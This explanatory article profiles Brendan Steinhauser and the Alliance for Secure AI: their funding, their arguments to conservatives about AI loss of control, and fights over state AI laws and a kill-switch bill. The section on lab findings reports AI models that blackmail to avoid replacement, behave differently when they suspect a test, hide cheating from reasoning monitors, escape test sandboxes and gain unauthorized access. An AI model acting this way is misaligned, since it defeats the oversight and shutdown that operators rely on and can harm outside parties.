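# Brendan Steinhauser and the conservative campaign against losing control of AI

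## Steinhauser's career and the Alliance for Secure AI

Brendan Steinhauser is a Republican political strategist from Texas who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a Washington nonprofit that campaigns for legal safeguards on advanced artificial intelligence. He was an early organizer in the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement against federal spending and taxes that began in 2009, and he later managed campaigns for Republicans in Congress. Since 2025 he has told conservatives that AI companies may build systems nobody can control, and that the government should step in before that happens.

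Steinhauser's campaign centers on the danger of loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. An example would be an AI agent that copies itself to outside servers when its operators try to switch it off. Misuse, by contrast, means people deliberately using AI to cause harm, as when a criminal gang has a model write code to break into a hospital's network. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, made the same distinction in a call for grant proposals.

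Misuse and loss of control call for different remedies. A company can do a good deal to prevent misuse by screening its customers and refusing certain requests, and the police can go after whoever did the harm. These measures do little if the system itself is the problem, and by the time the problem appears it may be too late to fix, so people who worry about loss of control emphasize testing a model before its release. It is also harder to persuade voters to worry about loss of control, because they already understand the threat from hackers and hostile governments, while a machine that will not turn off still sounds to many of them like something from a film.

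### From the Tea Party to Republican campaigns

Steinhauser grew up in Flatonia, a small Texas town, and studied government at the University of Texas. He earned a master's degree in statecraft and international affairs at the Institute of World Politics, a graduate school in Washington. He became known for his work at FreedomWorks, a national group that organized activists for lower taxes and smaller government. As its director of federal and state campaigns, he traveled to more than 40 states, according to the Alliance for Secure AI's *Meet the Team*, and organized local events that helped lead to the Tea Party.

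The largest event Steinhauser organized at FreedomWorks was the Taxpayer March on Washington of September 12, 2009. The Alliance, where he is chief executive, calls it the largest protest by limited-government activists in American history. Crowd estimates varied widely at the time, but even the low ones ran to tens of thousands of people. FreedomWorks provided paid staff and a national network, and volunteers made up most of the crowd. The march showed politicians in Washington a group of voters whose size they had not known how to measure. Democrats called the whole movement astroturf, meaning a campaign that an institution organizes and pays for but presents as a spontaneous uprising of citizens. Anyone who moves from that job to another cause with professional staff and wealthy backers is likely to face the same accusation.

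He also worked on criminal justice at Right on Crime, a conservative campaign with its roots in Texas. This work is less famous but may be the more useful precedent for understanding his AI work. Most voters thought of prison reform as a cause of the left, but Right on Crime argued for it from premises that conservatives already held: prisons cost taxpayers a great deal, and a government that does most things badly probably runs prisons badly too. Steinhauser's pitch on AI similarly uses reasoning familiar to conservatives to support a policy that is new to them.

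In 2012 he and his wife, Randan Steinhauser, opened Steinhauser Strategies, a public relations, government affairs and political consulting firm. The next year Senator John Cornyn of Texas hired him to manage his 2014 re-election campaign. Cornyn was then the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, the sort of incumbent Tea Party activists liked to challenge in primaries. Ted Cruz had beaten the Texas establishment's candidate for the state's other Senate seat the year before, so hiring a Tea Party organizer was a sensible precaution. Cornyn won both the primary and the general election, though a Republican incumbent in Texas had many other advantages. Steinhauser went on to work for Republican members of the House, including Dan Crenshaw and Michael McCaul of Texas. He therefore knows both how to organize angry constituents and what worries the politicians they confront.

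The voters he learned to organize have changed since then. FreedomWorks closed in 2024, and its president, Adam Brandon, blamed the gap between the group's leaders, who were still libertarians, and its members, who had become populists. Brandon had some reason to blame political change for his own organization's failure, and one closure is weak evidence about an electorate. But his account fits what happened to the Republican Party under Donald Trump. The Tea Party objected to government spending, taxes and debt. The populist right, which includes many of Trump's supporters, also distrusts large corporations.

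The change is nearly a precondition for Steinhauser's work. A strict libertarian who hears that AI companies are reckless will still ask why federal officials would do any better, and will probably conclude that federal regulation would be worse. A populist who already thinks that technology companies censor conservatives and harm children is much easier to persuade that somebody should supervise them. The old suspicion of Washington remains, however, and a campaign for federal rules has to keep overcoming it.

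### The Alliance

The Alliance for Secure AI opened to the public in June 2025, the month in which Steinhauser also published an op-ed on AI and the group began a run of television ads. Its legal name is Future Tech Insights Inc. It holds 501(c)(3) status, the tax category for charities, under a ruling that Granted's *Future Tech Insights Inc* dates to 2025. Donors to such a group can deduct their gifts. In return it may lobby only within limits and may not support or oppose candidates for office. (Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance of July 2026, the subject of SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026), is a different body.)

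At first, the Alliance presented itself mainly as an educator. Washington Examiner's *Brendan Steinhauser*, a contributor page, describes its purpose as educating policymakers and the public about what advanced AI will mean. In International Business Times' *Shifting the Narrative*, a friendly profile from around the launch, Steinhauser complained that companies were selling AI as a miracle cure while very few people asked "what we might be giving up along the way." He wanted to reach people on the left, right and center, and the Alliance was not then calling for a halt to AI development.

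In November 2026, the Alliance and other nonprofits sued several of the largest AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, in a San Francisco court under California's Unfair Competition Law. They warned of catastrophic risk and asked for a freeze on new models. The freeze would let existing models keep running, so they were not demanding that AI be abolished. But the lawsuit goes far beyond public education, so the group's early description of itself is out of date.

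The Alliance for Secure AI works on four policy areas: safety testing, liability, AI's effects on society, and national security. It lists testing first in *Our Priorities*, where it objects that the country has no consistent requirements for evaluating advanced AI and proposes baseline standards that would apply both before and after a company deploys a model. Of the four areas, testing bears most directly on loss of control, because developers need to find out whether a model resists correction while they can still decline to release it.

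Liability lets people harmed by an AI system make the company behind it pay. This works well for ordinary injuries, where there is a victim, a defendant and a court, but less well for the worst cases, since no company could pay for a catastrophe and there might be no survivors to compensate. Still, the prospect of a lawsuit can make a company careful in advance, and to that extent liability supports testing.

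As part of its work on AI's effects on society, the Alliance runs a website called JobLoss.ai, where its own count of jobs lost to AI had passed 125,000 by June 2026. Any such count depends heavily on how one decides whether AI, rather than a weak quarter or an earlier hiring spree, caused a layoff. In its national security work, the Alliance supports export controls on advanced chips.

The Alliance is bipartisan, and it neither has nor claims to have a specifically conservative program. Its staff come from both parties. Anang Mittal, who runs the creative side, was head of digital for the Speaker of the House and before that creative director for Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader in the Senate. Peyton Hornberger, the communications director, and Dylan Oliver, the social media manager, came from Young Americans for Liberty, a libertarian student organization. On the Democratic side,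 Stephanie Justice, the press secretary, worked for the Democratic National Committee in the 2024 election. Riki Parikh, the policy director, worked for two Democratic senators, Michael Bennet and Mark Warner, and at Meta and LinkedIn. Caleb Knapp, the senior policy manager, was a regional turnout director for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign.

Of the ten people on the Alliance's staff list, the two with policy titles both come from Democratic politics, while the chief executive and the heads of communications and creative work come from the right. The Alliance seems to make several arguments for one set of policies, with Steinhauser making the conservative argument to other conservatives. The group's first advertising already carried different messages for different political audiences. The staff split seems too little evidence to conclude that the Alliance is presenting Democratic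 policies as conservative ones, because the staff is small and hiring patterns in Washington have many causes. Testing requirements and chip controls also have Republican supporters.

Besides television appearances and opinion articles, the Alliance for Secure AI produces a weekly newsletter, the Alliance AI Brief, for federal and state policymakers and their staff. Steinhauser also sits on the board of the AI Policy Institute, which publishes opinion polls on AI. When he cites one of these polls to show that voters want AI regulation, he is citing an organization he helps govern. The polls may be sound, but it makes sense to look for a pollster without a stake in the answer before relying on them.

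### Where the money comes from

The Alliance's first tax return, which Siviq reproduces from IRS data, covers August 20 to December 31, 2024, so the corporation existed about ten months before its public launch. Most accounts date the Alliance to 2025. During the months covered by the return, it received $100,000 in contributions and one dollar of interest, incurred $4,143 in outside contractors' fees and paid no salaries. It planned for 2025, set up operations and began researching the hiring of a team.

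Steinhauser signed the return as chief executive in April 2025. People commonly call him the Alliance's founder, and he has been its public face from the start. But the return also lists four other officers and directors, each working one hour a week without pay.

Jason Schukraft was president and treasurer. He joined Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, in April 2022 and has made grants there on AI governance, according to its *Jason Schukraft*. The secretary was Molly Kovite, who has worked at Coefficient Giving since January 2021 and is now its general counsel, according to its *Molly Kovite*. One director, Page Hedley, was running the AI program at Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and had earlier advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, according to The Org's *Page Hedley*. The other director was a Mike Levine, probably the consultant who led communications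 at Open Philanthropy for five years, according to TSD's *Mike Levine*, though the name is common.

Steinhauser is a Texas strategist with an office in Washington, but his corporation gave the IRS a San Francisco address, 182 Howard Street, number 225, which is Open Philanthropy's mailing address.

Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Some of the movement's donors fund much of the work on AI safety. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, most of its grant money comes from the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

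Open Philanthropy's people were almost certainly involved in setting up the Alliance. According to the return, two Open Philanthropy employees held the corporation's senior offices, and its mail went to Open Philanthropy's address. The return does not show whether Open Philanthropy, or Moskovitz and Tuna, supplied the $100,000, because the public copy withholds the contributor's name, as the law allows for public charities. The Alliance must have received much more money in 2025, since $100,000 would cover little of the cost of ten salaries and a six-figure advertising campaign, but the source of that money is unknown.

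The money could plausibly have come from somebody else. Coefficient Giving argues that policy advocates do better with donors who fit their politics, and that right-of-center groups in particular benefit from "identifiably right-of-center funders," so it often advises other donors on their giving instead of pooling the money itself. Schukraft now works to find a wider range of funders for the organizations in its portfolio on global catastrophic risks. A group like Steinhauser's, led by a conservative and addressing an audience that distrusts California billionaires, is a natural candidate for this approach, though none of this identifies a donor either.

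Who funds the campaign has no bearing on whether AI systems can escape human control, or on how good the campaign's arguments are. It matters more for the claim that conservatives are rising up against the AI companies of their own accord, because a campaign can look like a grassroots movement for as long as someone funds it.

Future tax filings could settle part of this question. Private foundations have to name their grantees, so a grant from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, would appear in its tax return. Grants recommended by Open Philanthropy also go through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a sponsoring charity from which a donor recommends gifts. Such a grant would appear under the sponsoring charity's name, and the donor could stay anonymous permanently.

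## The argument to conservatives: control, Big Tech and China

Steinhauser made his case to the right in *Why Conservatives Must Lead on Securing AI*, an op-ed that the conservative news site Townhall published on June 21, 2025. He warns readers about technology companies that have already censored them, a government that could use AI to spy on them, the Chinese Communist Party, and terrorists or hostile states with AI-designed weapons. Very little of the op-ed is about humans losing control of AI.

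He begins with Big Tech, which many of his readers already resent. He accuses the companies of censoring conservatives and colluding with the Biden administration, and he cites the Covid-19 pandemic as proof that nobody should give Google, Meta or OpenAI a "blank check" to build advanced AI. The complaint has some basis. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told Congress in 2024 that the Biden White House had repeatedly pressed his company to take down posts about the pandemic. That year the Supreme Court threw out a lawsuit over the same kind of pressure for lack of standing, without deciding whether the pressure was legal. OpenAI ran no social network, so Steinhauser needs a different argument for including it. He argues that money and power are accumulating in San Francisco among companies that lean left.

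He then warns that companies and government could together use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, to track people's movements, punish "bad behavior" and silence dissent. He cites the National Security Agency spying scandal of 2013 and says AI could make the next one far worse. This fear complicates the case for mandatory testing. A law requiring companies to show their best models to federal testers also gives the government early access to those models, and a reader who worries about the "deep state" may well ask what else it would do with them. In the op-ed, he avoids the problem by staying vague, calling for "proper safeguards" without naming a bill, agency or test.

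The piece is strongest on national security. Steinhauser invokes Ronald Reagan and peace through strength, and warns that enemies could use AI to create a new bioweapon that kills hundreds of millions of people, or to take over power and water systems. He adds that AI-powered cyberattacks are already happening. Testing is clearly useful here, because a company can find out before release whether its model will help someone make a pathogen or break into a mock power plant.

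All four fears are about misuse or concentrated power, and all four depend on AI doing what its owner wants. A conservative could therefore agree with the whole op-ed and still conclude that the right people should control AI and build it as fast as they can. The op-ed comes closest to discussing loss of control in its mention of AI's "very real threat to humanity" and its question about why Zuckerberg wants superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in nearly every field), but it doesn't develop either point.

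Steinhauser's next op-ed for Townhall, *AI Is the Issue of Our Time—and Big Tech Knows It* (2025), is about the industry's political spending and OpenAI's subpoenas to two nonprofit critics, Encode and The Midas Project. In *Will Investing In AI Cost Us Our Humanity?*, written for another conservative site, he discusses military AI and complains that the industry's allies in government ignore the words "responsible use" in a Trump executive order.

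Starting with dangers that an audience already believes in makes sense, but the appeal to censorship works only while the companies and the right are enemies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. A reader who stopped opposing Meta after that donation has one less reason to want safeguards, though Meta's models are no easier to control.

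### The argument about control

Steinhauser makes his argument about control most directly in quotes for *What Happens When AI Starts to Think for Itself*, an undated Village Voice article that reads as promotion. He says AI companies may build AGI and then superintelligence within a decade or two, but do not know how to make such a system follow human goals, a problem researchers call alignment. "They'd better solve alignment, and they are not even close," he says. The companies are also in a race, he argues, "and when there's a race, people cut corners." He warns that if people wait until AI has outmatched them, it will be too late to fix their mistakes. He compares this to building an airplane without a landing system, and says nobody should build AGI without knowing how to control it and, if necessary, shut it off.

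The comparison suits his purposes because even people who dislike regulation expect someone to inspect a new airliner before it carries passengers. But it hides the lack of an agreed test for whether a system smarter than its testers will stay under control, whereas engineers know what a safe landing is and can watch a plane make one.

He also doesn't explain why a machine would resist. The usual explanation among researchers starts with how models are trained. Developers reward results that score well rather than writing a model's goals line by line, and they cannot yet reliably check what goals it has learned. A system can pursue almost any goal better if it stays switched on and keeps its access to computers, so a capable system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to get around whoever is trying to correct it, even if it is neither malicious nor conscious.

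Conservative sceptics notice when this step is missing. A columnist at The Daily Wire granted that AI hackers will do real damage but complained that an Anthropic whistleblower never explained "how AI can go from hacking one website to destroying humanity." The same complaint applies to Steinhauser's op-eds. The objection is fair against claims about extinction but weaker against the narrower worry about losing control, because an AI system that its operators could not shut down would be a serious problem even if it did not threaten extinction.

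The Village Voice article also misreports the survey figure that Steinhauser is responding to when he says "I hope that they are wrong." It claims that 69 percent of machine learning researchers in a 2022 survey by AI Impacts saw a chance that AI could cause extinction or catastrophe. In that survey, 69 percent was the share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. The median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5 percent.

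### What the laboratories have found

Steinhauser says that today's models show only the beginning of misalignment, just after the article mentions models that lie, blackmail and threaten users. Neither he nor the article names a test, but the blackmail example almost certainly comes from Anthropic's 2025 experiments. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 that May, Anthropic had the model work as an assistant at a fictional company, where it read emails suggesting that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the model often turned to blackmail to avoid being shut down.

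In June 2025 Anthropic's researchers published *Agentic Misalignment*, which extended the experiment to 16 models from several companies. The best-known figures come from a version in which the model had instructions to advance American interests, its company had since changed its goals, and an executive was about to replace it with a model that shared the new ones. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

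These rates don't show how often the models would resort to blackmail outside a scenario built to provoke it. The researchers had deliberately left the models few options besides blackmail and failure, and they knew of no such case in a real deployment. When they had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the situation was real, it chose blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which its output described the situation as real and 6.5 percent of those in which its output described it as a test. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, stressed in an op-ed excerpted in OODA Loop's *Anthropic C.E.O.: Don’t Let A.I. Companies off the Hook* that the model had not done this in the real world. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point was to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people." Steinhauser is using the experiment much as its designers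 hoped someone would. It shows that safety training did not reliably stop these models from harming people in the experiment to protect themselves or their goals.

Newer tests have had mixed results. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, a task that would lead to another AI being shut down. All seven misbehaved in at least some runs to protect it (Fortune 2026). But in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, reported that special training had cut the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model secretly broke rules in their tests from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. Part of the drop may have come from the model recognizing that it was being tested.

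An earlier OpenAI experiment may be more worrying than the blackmail. Developers read a model's written reasoning to check for misbehavior. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025) describes how OpenAI penalized a model in training when that reasoning showed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. If a company can accidentally teach a model to conceal its behavior, a clean test result is less reassuring. This is awkward for a campaign that puts testing first, but it is also a reason to have outsiders check how a company trained its model.

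In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models in a sandbox, a closed environment with limited internet access, when they used an unknown software flaw to get out. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an op-ed on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, the models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and roamed the internet unchecked for four days. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside companies. CSET's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) adds Meta to these companies and describes all of the models as having broken out of their test environments. That description fits OpenAI's case better than Anthropic's, where an outside vendor had mistakenly given the models internet access.

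The Alliance's November lawsuit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), opens with the OpenAI escape and alleges that the company took days to discover it. It then cites reports that companies were investigating thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and other "loss of control" events, including an attempt to hack a University of New Mexico library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The complaint uses "loss of control" to describe models that acted without human intervention, which is a much broader definition than a system nobody can correct or shut down. Its examples describe agents that nobody was watching closely enough, not agents that resisted people trying to stop them.

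Steinhauser told International Business Times that "right now, we don't know that we can" keep AI aligned with human values. The evidence so far best supports that more cautious statement. His claim that the companies are "not even close" goes beyond what any of these tests show. Still, OpenAI's models escaped by finding a previously unknown flaw, and more capable models will be better at finding such flaws, so escapes should get worse unless containment improves at least as fast.

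After the OpenAI incident, the Alliance backed the AI Kill Switch Act, which closely follows the airplane comparison. The bill would require frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, to keep the technical ability to slow their models down or shut them off. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the homeland security secretary would decide when to act, and the triggers include attempts by an AI to evade shutdown, at least 10 deaths, $100 million in damage, and loss of control. Lieu, a California Democrat who introduced the bill with Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, points out that the government had to use an export control order in June 2026 to get Anthropic's two most powerful models offline because it had no tool designed for that purpose.

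The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* dismisses the bill as policy inspired by science fiction, a weak objection after July. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, makes the better objection that most controls of this kind apply in only one country and that most do not reach models people run on their own machines. A switch in OpenAI's data center would not stop a copy running somewhere else.

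### China and the cost of safeguards

Steinhauser wants to hold China back and also negotiate with it. The Alliance for Secure AI would limit adversaries' access to the most advanced American chips and close the loopholes that let buyers divert them, and Steinhauser has called for a U.S.-China agreement on governing AI. These positions are compatible. Reagan, his model for confronting Communists, signed a treaty with the Soviet Union in 1987 that eliminated a class of missiles and let each side inspect the other.

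Chips are the obvious thing to restrict, because training a frontier model takes an enormous number of them. In Senate testimony, Feith (2026) said that China's best AI chips are much less capable than America's and are falling further behind, in significant part because of export controls. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls "a failure" shortly after they had forced the company to write down $5.5 billion of inventory (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*).

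The Trump administration has moved toward Huang's position. In January 2026 it formally permitted exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing called the H200 six times better than the best chip then available to China. Steinhauser is therefore at odds with a Republican president on the part of his program that China hawks should find easiest to accept.

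Chip controls would do nothing about an American model that escapes from an American laboratory. They bear on loss of control only indirectly, by giving American companies a lead that they could use to proceed more cautiously. Steinhauser's opponents reply that safeguards at home would eliminate that lead. A former White House official wrote in The Daily Wire that "we cannot regulate ourselves into second place," but also wanted Washington to stop making AI policy one emergency at a time. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI. Transformer reports that in 2024 his firm paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety testing, would "let China take the lead on AI."

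Transformer also doubts that China is running the same race. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Beijing has also made no concerted effort to centralize computing power, which a serious state push for AGI would require. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, whose employees helped set up the Alliance.) If this is right, it weakens both the case against safeguards and some of Steinhauser's own rhetoric, since he also uses the Chinese threat to get conservatives to listen.

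The most useful reply to the objection is to accept the race and estimate what safeguards would cost. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander considers bills that make the largest companies publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test models for catastrophic abilities. He guesses that the testing might cost a company $25 million, about a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion it would take to train a model like GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1 percent of the cost of training. He allows another 1 percent for the next round of demands, such as outside audits. If America has ten times China's computing power, rules that add 2 percent to the cost of training would cut the advantage to about 9.8 times.

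Alexander compares this with the effect of chip exports. Citing calculations by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, he says that selling China one type of advanced chip then under discussion would cut America's advantage from between 10 and 30 times to about 2 times. He wrote before the H200 decision, and these are rough estimates by someone sympathetic to safety rules. But even if he were wrong about the cost of testing by a factor of ten, exports would still matter far more. It is therefore hard to justify opposing testing because of China while supporting the chip sales.

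The reply is less convincing about time than about money. Alexander put the American lead at one to two years. If that lead shrank to three months, a month of testing before each release would use up a third of it, although a company can keep training its next model while testers examine the last one.

It also covers only some of what the Alliance for Secure AI wants. Alexander thinks rules on the users of AI could do real damage. His example is a Colorado law that makes schools, hospitals and businesses check their AI systems for discrimination every year. He fears it would slow the adoption of AI, which is where he expects China to compete hardest. The Alliance wants to update liability law for harms that include discriminatory decisions by AI, which could do similar damage, depending on the details.

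The freeze that the Alliance asked a court for in November 2026 would stop new models at five companies, all of them American, and no estimate of 1 or 2 percent applies to it. Someone who thinks the next models could escape everyone's control might accept the freeze anyway, since it would hardly matter which country had built them. A conservative drawn to the cause by the idea of peace through strength probably would not, unless China agreed to stop too.

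## Television ads and the fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Congress had passed very few rules for AI companies, so little would have replaced the state laws. These included rules on sexually explicit and political deepfakes, as Duffy reported in *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium*. Reason, in *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, put the number of state AI laws at nearly 100, with nearly 1,000 more on the way.

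Republicans were moving the bill through the Senate under a procedure that needs only a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes but requires every provision to directly affect the budget. A plain ban on state AI laws would have failed that test. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that under his version a state could draw on a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if it gave up regulating AI for ten years. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that a loophole put all $42 billion of federal broadband funding at risk, which few states could have afforded to turn down.

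The moratorium's supporters pointed out that each state can define AI and demand paperwork in its own way, and a company that sells software nationally has to satisfy all of them. The American Innovators Network, a startup lobby, said that doing so "on a paper-thin budget" had become "a complete barrier to entry," in a statement that Cruz's committee published in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, which is close to the tech industry, argued that a state-by-state system would slow America down in its race with China. Big companies can afford the lawyers, but they wanted the moratorium too. It was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

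The patchwork argument is probably strongest for frontier models, which a few companies build and release everywhere at once. It supports having one national test for loss of control rather than fifty state tests, but the moratorium did not include a national test. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network told the Tribune that if Washington does nothing and also stops the states from acting, it has decided to "prioritize innovation over everything else."

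### Two ads for two audiences

Steinhauser made a states' rights argument against the moratorium. On June 27, six days after his Townhall op-ed and while the Alliance was still preparing its ads, he told the Tribune that states have a "compelling interest" in protecting their citizens. He also said that states serve as laboratories where legislators can try out laws before Congress builds on them.

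It launched them the following Monday, June 30. The Hill's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025) described a six-figure campaign in the Washington area, with one spot for the right and one for the left. In the spot for Fox News and Newsmax, Cruz asks Elon Musk, "What are the odds of killer robots annihilating humanity?" Musk answers, "Likely 20 percent." Steve Bannon, the former Trump aide who hosts the *War Room* podcast, then warns that what tech companies call productivity means eliminating human workers. In the spot for CNN and MSNBC, the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein predicts that AI will be "the single most disruptive thing to hit labor markets — ever," and Senator Bernie Sanders says that the viewer's job will be gone in 10 or 15 years.

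Both spots rely on people taking a warning more seriously from someone on their own side. Both also appeal to worries about work, a subject on which Bannon and Sanders say nearly the same thing. Only the spot for conservatives mentions killer robots. The spot for liberals, as The Hill quoted it, leaves out loss of control. The Alliance may have thought that liberals would dismiss such talk as industry hype, or that Musk was the wrong person to deliver it to them.

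"We talk to everyone," Steinhauser told International Business Times, and the Alliance can use different words for different audiences without contradicting itself. AI could both put people out of work and escape human control, and the Alliance was not promising liberals one policy and conservatives another. Tailoring would become a problem if the group told each audience something it would be embarrassed for the other to hear, but neither spot seems to come close to that.

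The ad's editing is easier to criticize. Musk's fuller answer was "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent" within ten years, according to Tribune News Service's *Ted Cruz's Campaign to Keep Government Out of AI*. Cruz replied that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. The lines The Hill quoted from the ad leave out the lower number and Cruz's reply, so a viewer could think Cruz was alarmed about AI, when he was leading the fight to stop states from regulating it. The 20 percent figure is also only Musk's guess.

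### Why the moratorium failed

At around 4:30 a.m. on July 1, less than a day after the ads began running, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

The moratorium's opponents had nearly enough votes before that. On June 27 the Tribune listed Republican senators Josh Hawley, Rand Paul, Ron Johnson and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee among its fiercest critics. Most of the 47 Democrats appeared to oppose it too, and if all of them did, the four Republicans would give opponents a majority. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* recounted that legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also opposed it. The Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, called the idea a "federal AI power grab." On Bannon's podcast, Hawley had promised to fight it on the Senate floor.

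The count then became less certain because Blackburn made a deal with Cruz over the weekend. Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* that the deal would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's images and likenesses. By the end of Monday, Blackburn had abandoned the deal and was sponsoring the amendment to remove the moratorium, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025).

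Blackburn's change of mind, the most important in the episode, came on the day the ads launched. That timing is the best evidence that the ads had influence, but it is weak evidence. Her stated reasons were about protecting children and creators, and the ads didn't deal with either. She had also been defending Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers' voices and likenesses. Senator John Cornyn, an old client of Steinhauser's, had "been concerned" about the moratorium too, but his stated concern was what it would do to Texas's new AI law, and he doubted that Congress could write AI rules that would keep up with the technology.

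The tally also makes the Senate look more united than it was. Cruz accepted defeat and voted against his own plan, as Brodkin (2025) reported in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. Many other Republicans who voted to strip the moratorium had not publicly opposed it, and some may have joined the vote because it was already lost, without changing their minds. Steinhauser and the Alliance were a small, late addition to a coalition that was already close to winning. They may have helped keep senators from wavering, but the evidence doesn't show that they did.

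### Cruz's bill and Trump's order

Cruz returned in September 2025 with a "light-touch" plan for AI and a bill called the SANDBOX Act, as Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) reported. The bill would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from particular federal rules. A company could renew a waiver for up to a decade if it disclosed the risks to safety and consumers and took steps to reduce them. The bill did not override state laws, but one stated aim of Cruz's wider plan was to prevent a patchwork of them.

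No federal rule then required companies to test a model for loss of control, so the SANDBOX Act could not have waived one. The bill mattered to Steinhauser mainly because Cruz wrote it. As Lawfare pointed out, about 37 percent of the Senate's AI bills fell under Cruz's committee, so a federal testing law would probably need his cooperation.

That summer, Steinhauser had told the Houston Chronicle that Cruz saw no perfect choice but thought "we have to beat China." Steinhauser answered that if either country built something that led to catastrophe, "we're in the same boat." This is a good reply if the catastrophe is loss of control, but not if it is a weapon that its owner controls.

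The White House then tried to add preemption, a federal override of state laws, to the annual defense bill, but Congress left it out. Trump's advisers turned to an executive order. Nguyen's *The far right is mobilizing against Trump AI czar David Sacks* describes how Bannon's program tried to repeat the campaign that had helped to kill the moratorium. This time the campaign failed. In July the populists had needed a few senators to break with their party, but Trump could issue an order on his own and had already said he wanted one. He signed it on December 11, 2025.

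A president cannot repeal state laws, so Trump used lawsuits and the threat of withheld funding against them. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" laws and deny the states that had them some of their leftover broadband money. Trump argued that fifty sets of rules burden companies, especially startups, that some states force ideological bias into models, and that some regulate beyond their own borders. As an example of bias, he cited a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination," which he said might make models give false answers.

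The order also contained an exception for child safety laws, but the exception limited only what Trump's advisers could propose to Congress, not the lawsuits or the funding cuts. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, worried that legislators around the country would hold back from legislating regardless of the exceptions. The previous month, she and 15 colleagues from both parties had asked Cruz and Cornyn to defend Texas's law.

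Steinhauser defended Texas's law too, telling The Texas Tribune that it was a necessary step to "pump the brakes" on AI and that without safeguards "big tech just sort of runs the country and we don't have a say." But the law does very little to slow the building of frontier models. It bars government agencies from using AI to give people "social scores" and companies from designing AI tools that incite self-harm, violence or crime. These rules may be sensible, but a company could obey all of them while training a model that would resist being shut down.

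His better argument was that Congress was deadlocked, while Texas had gotten Republicans and Democrats to agree on something. He also argued that states are best placed to make these decisions, which goes further than his position in June, when he described state laws as a foundation for federal ones. The earlier position suits his cause better, because Texas has no obvious way to test a model that a company trains in California, while the federal government could test models for everyone.

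### The White House framework

On March 20, 2026, in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House asked Congress for a national law that would override state laws imposing "undue burdens." It also said that states should not regulate AI development at all, because development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. This argument is serious, because a California law requiring safety tests before a model's release would affect the whole country, including Texans, who have no vote in California.

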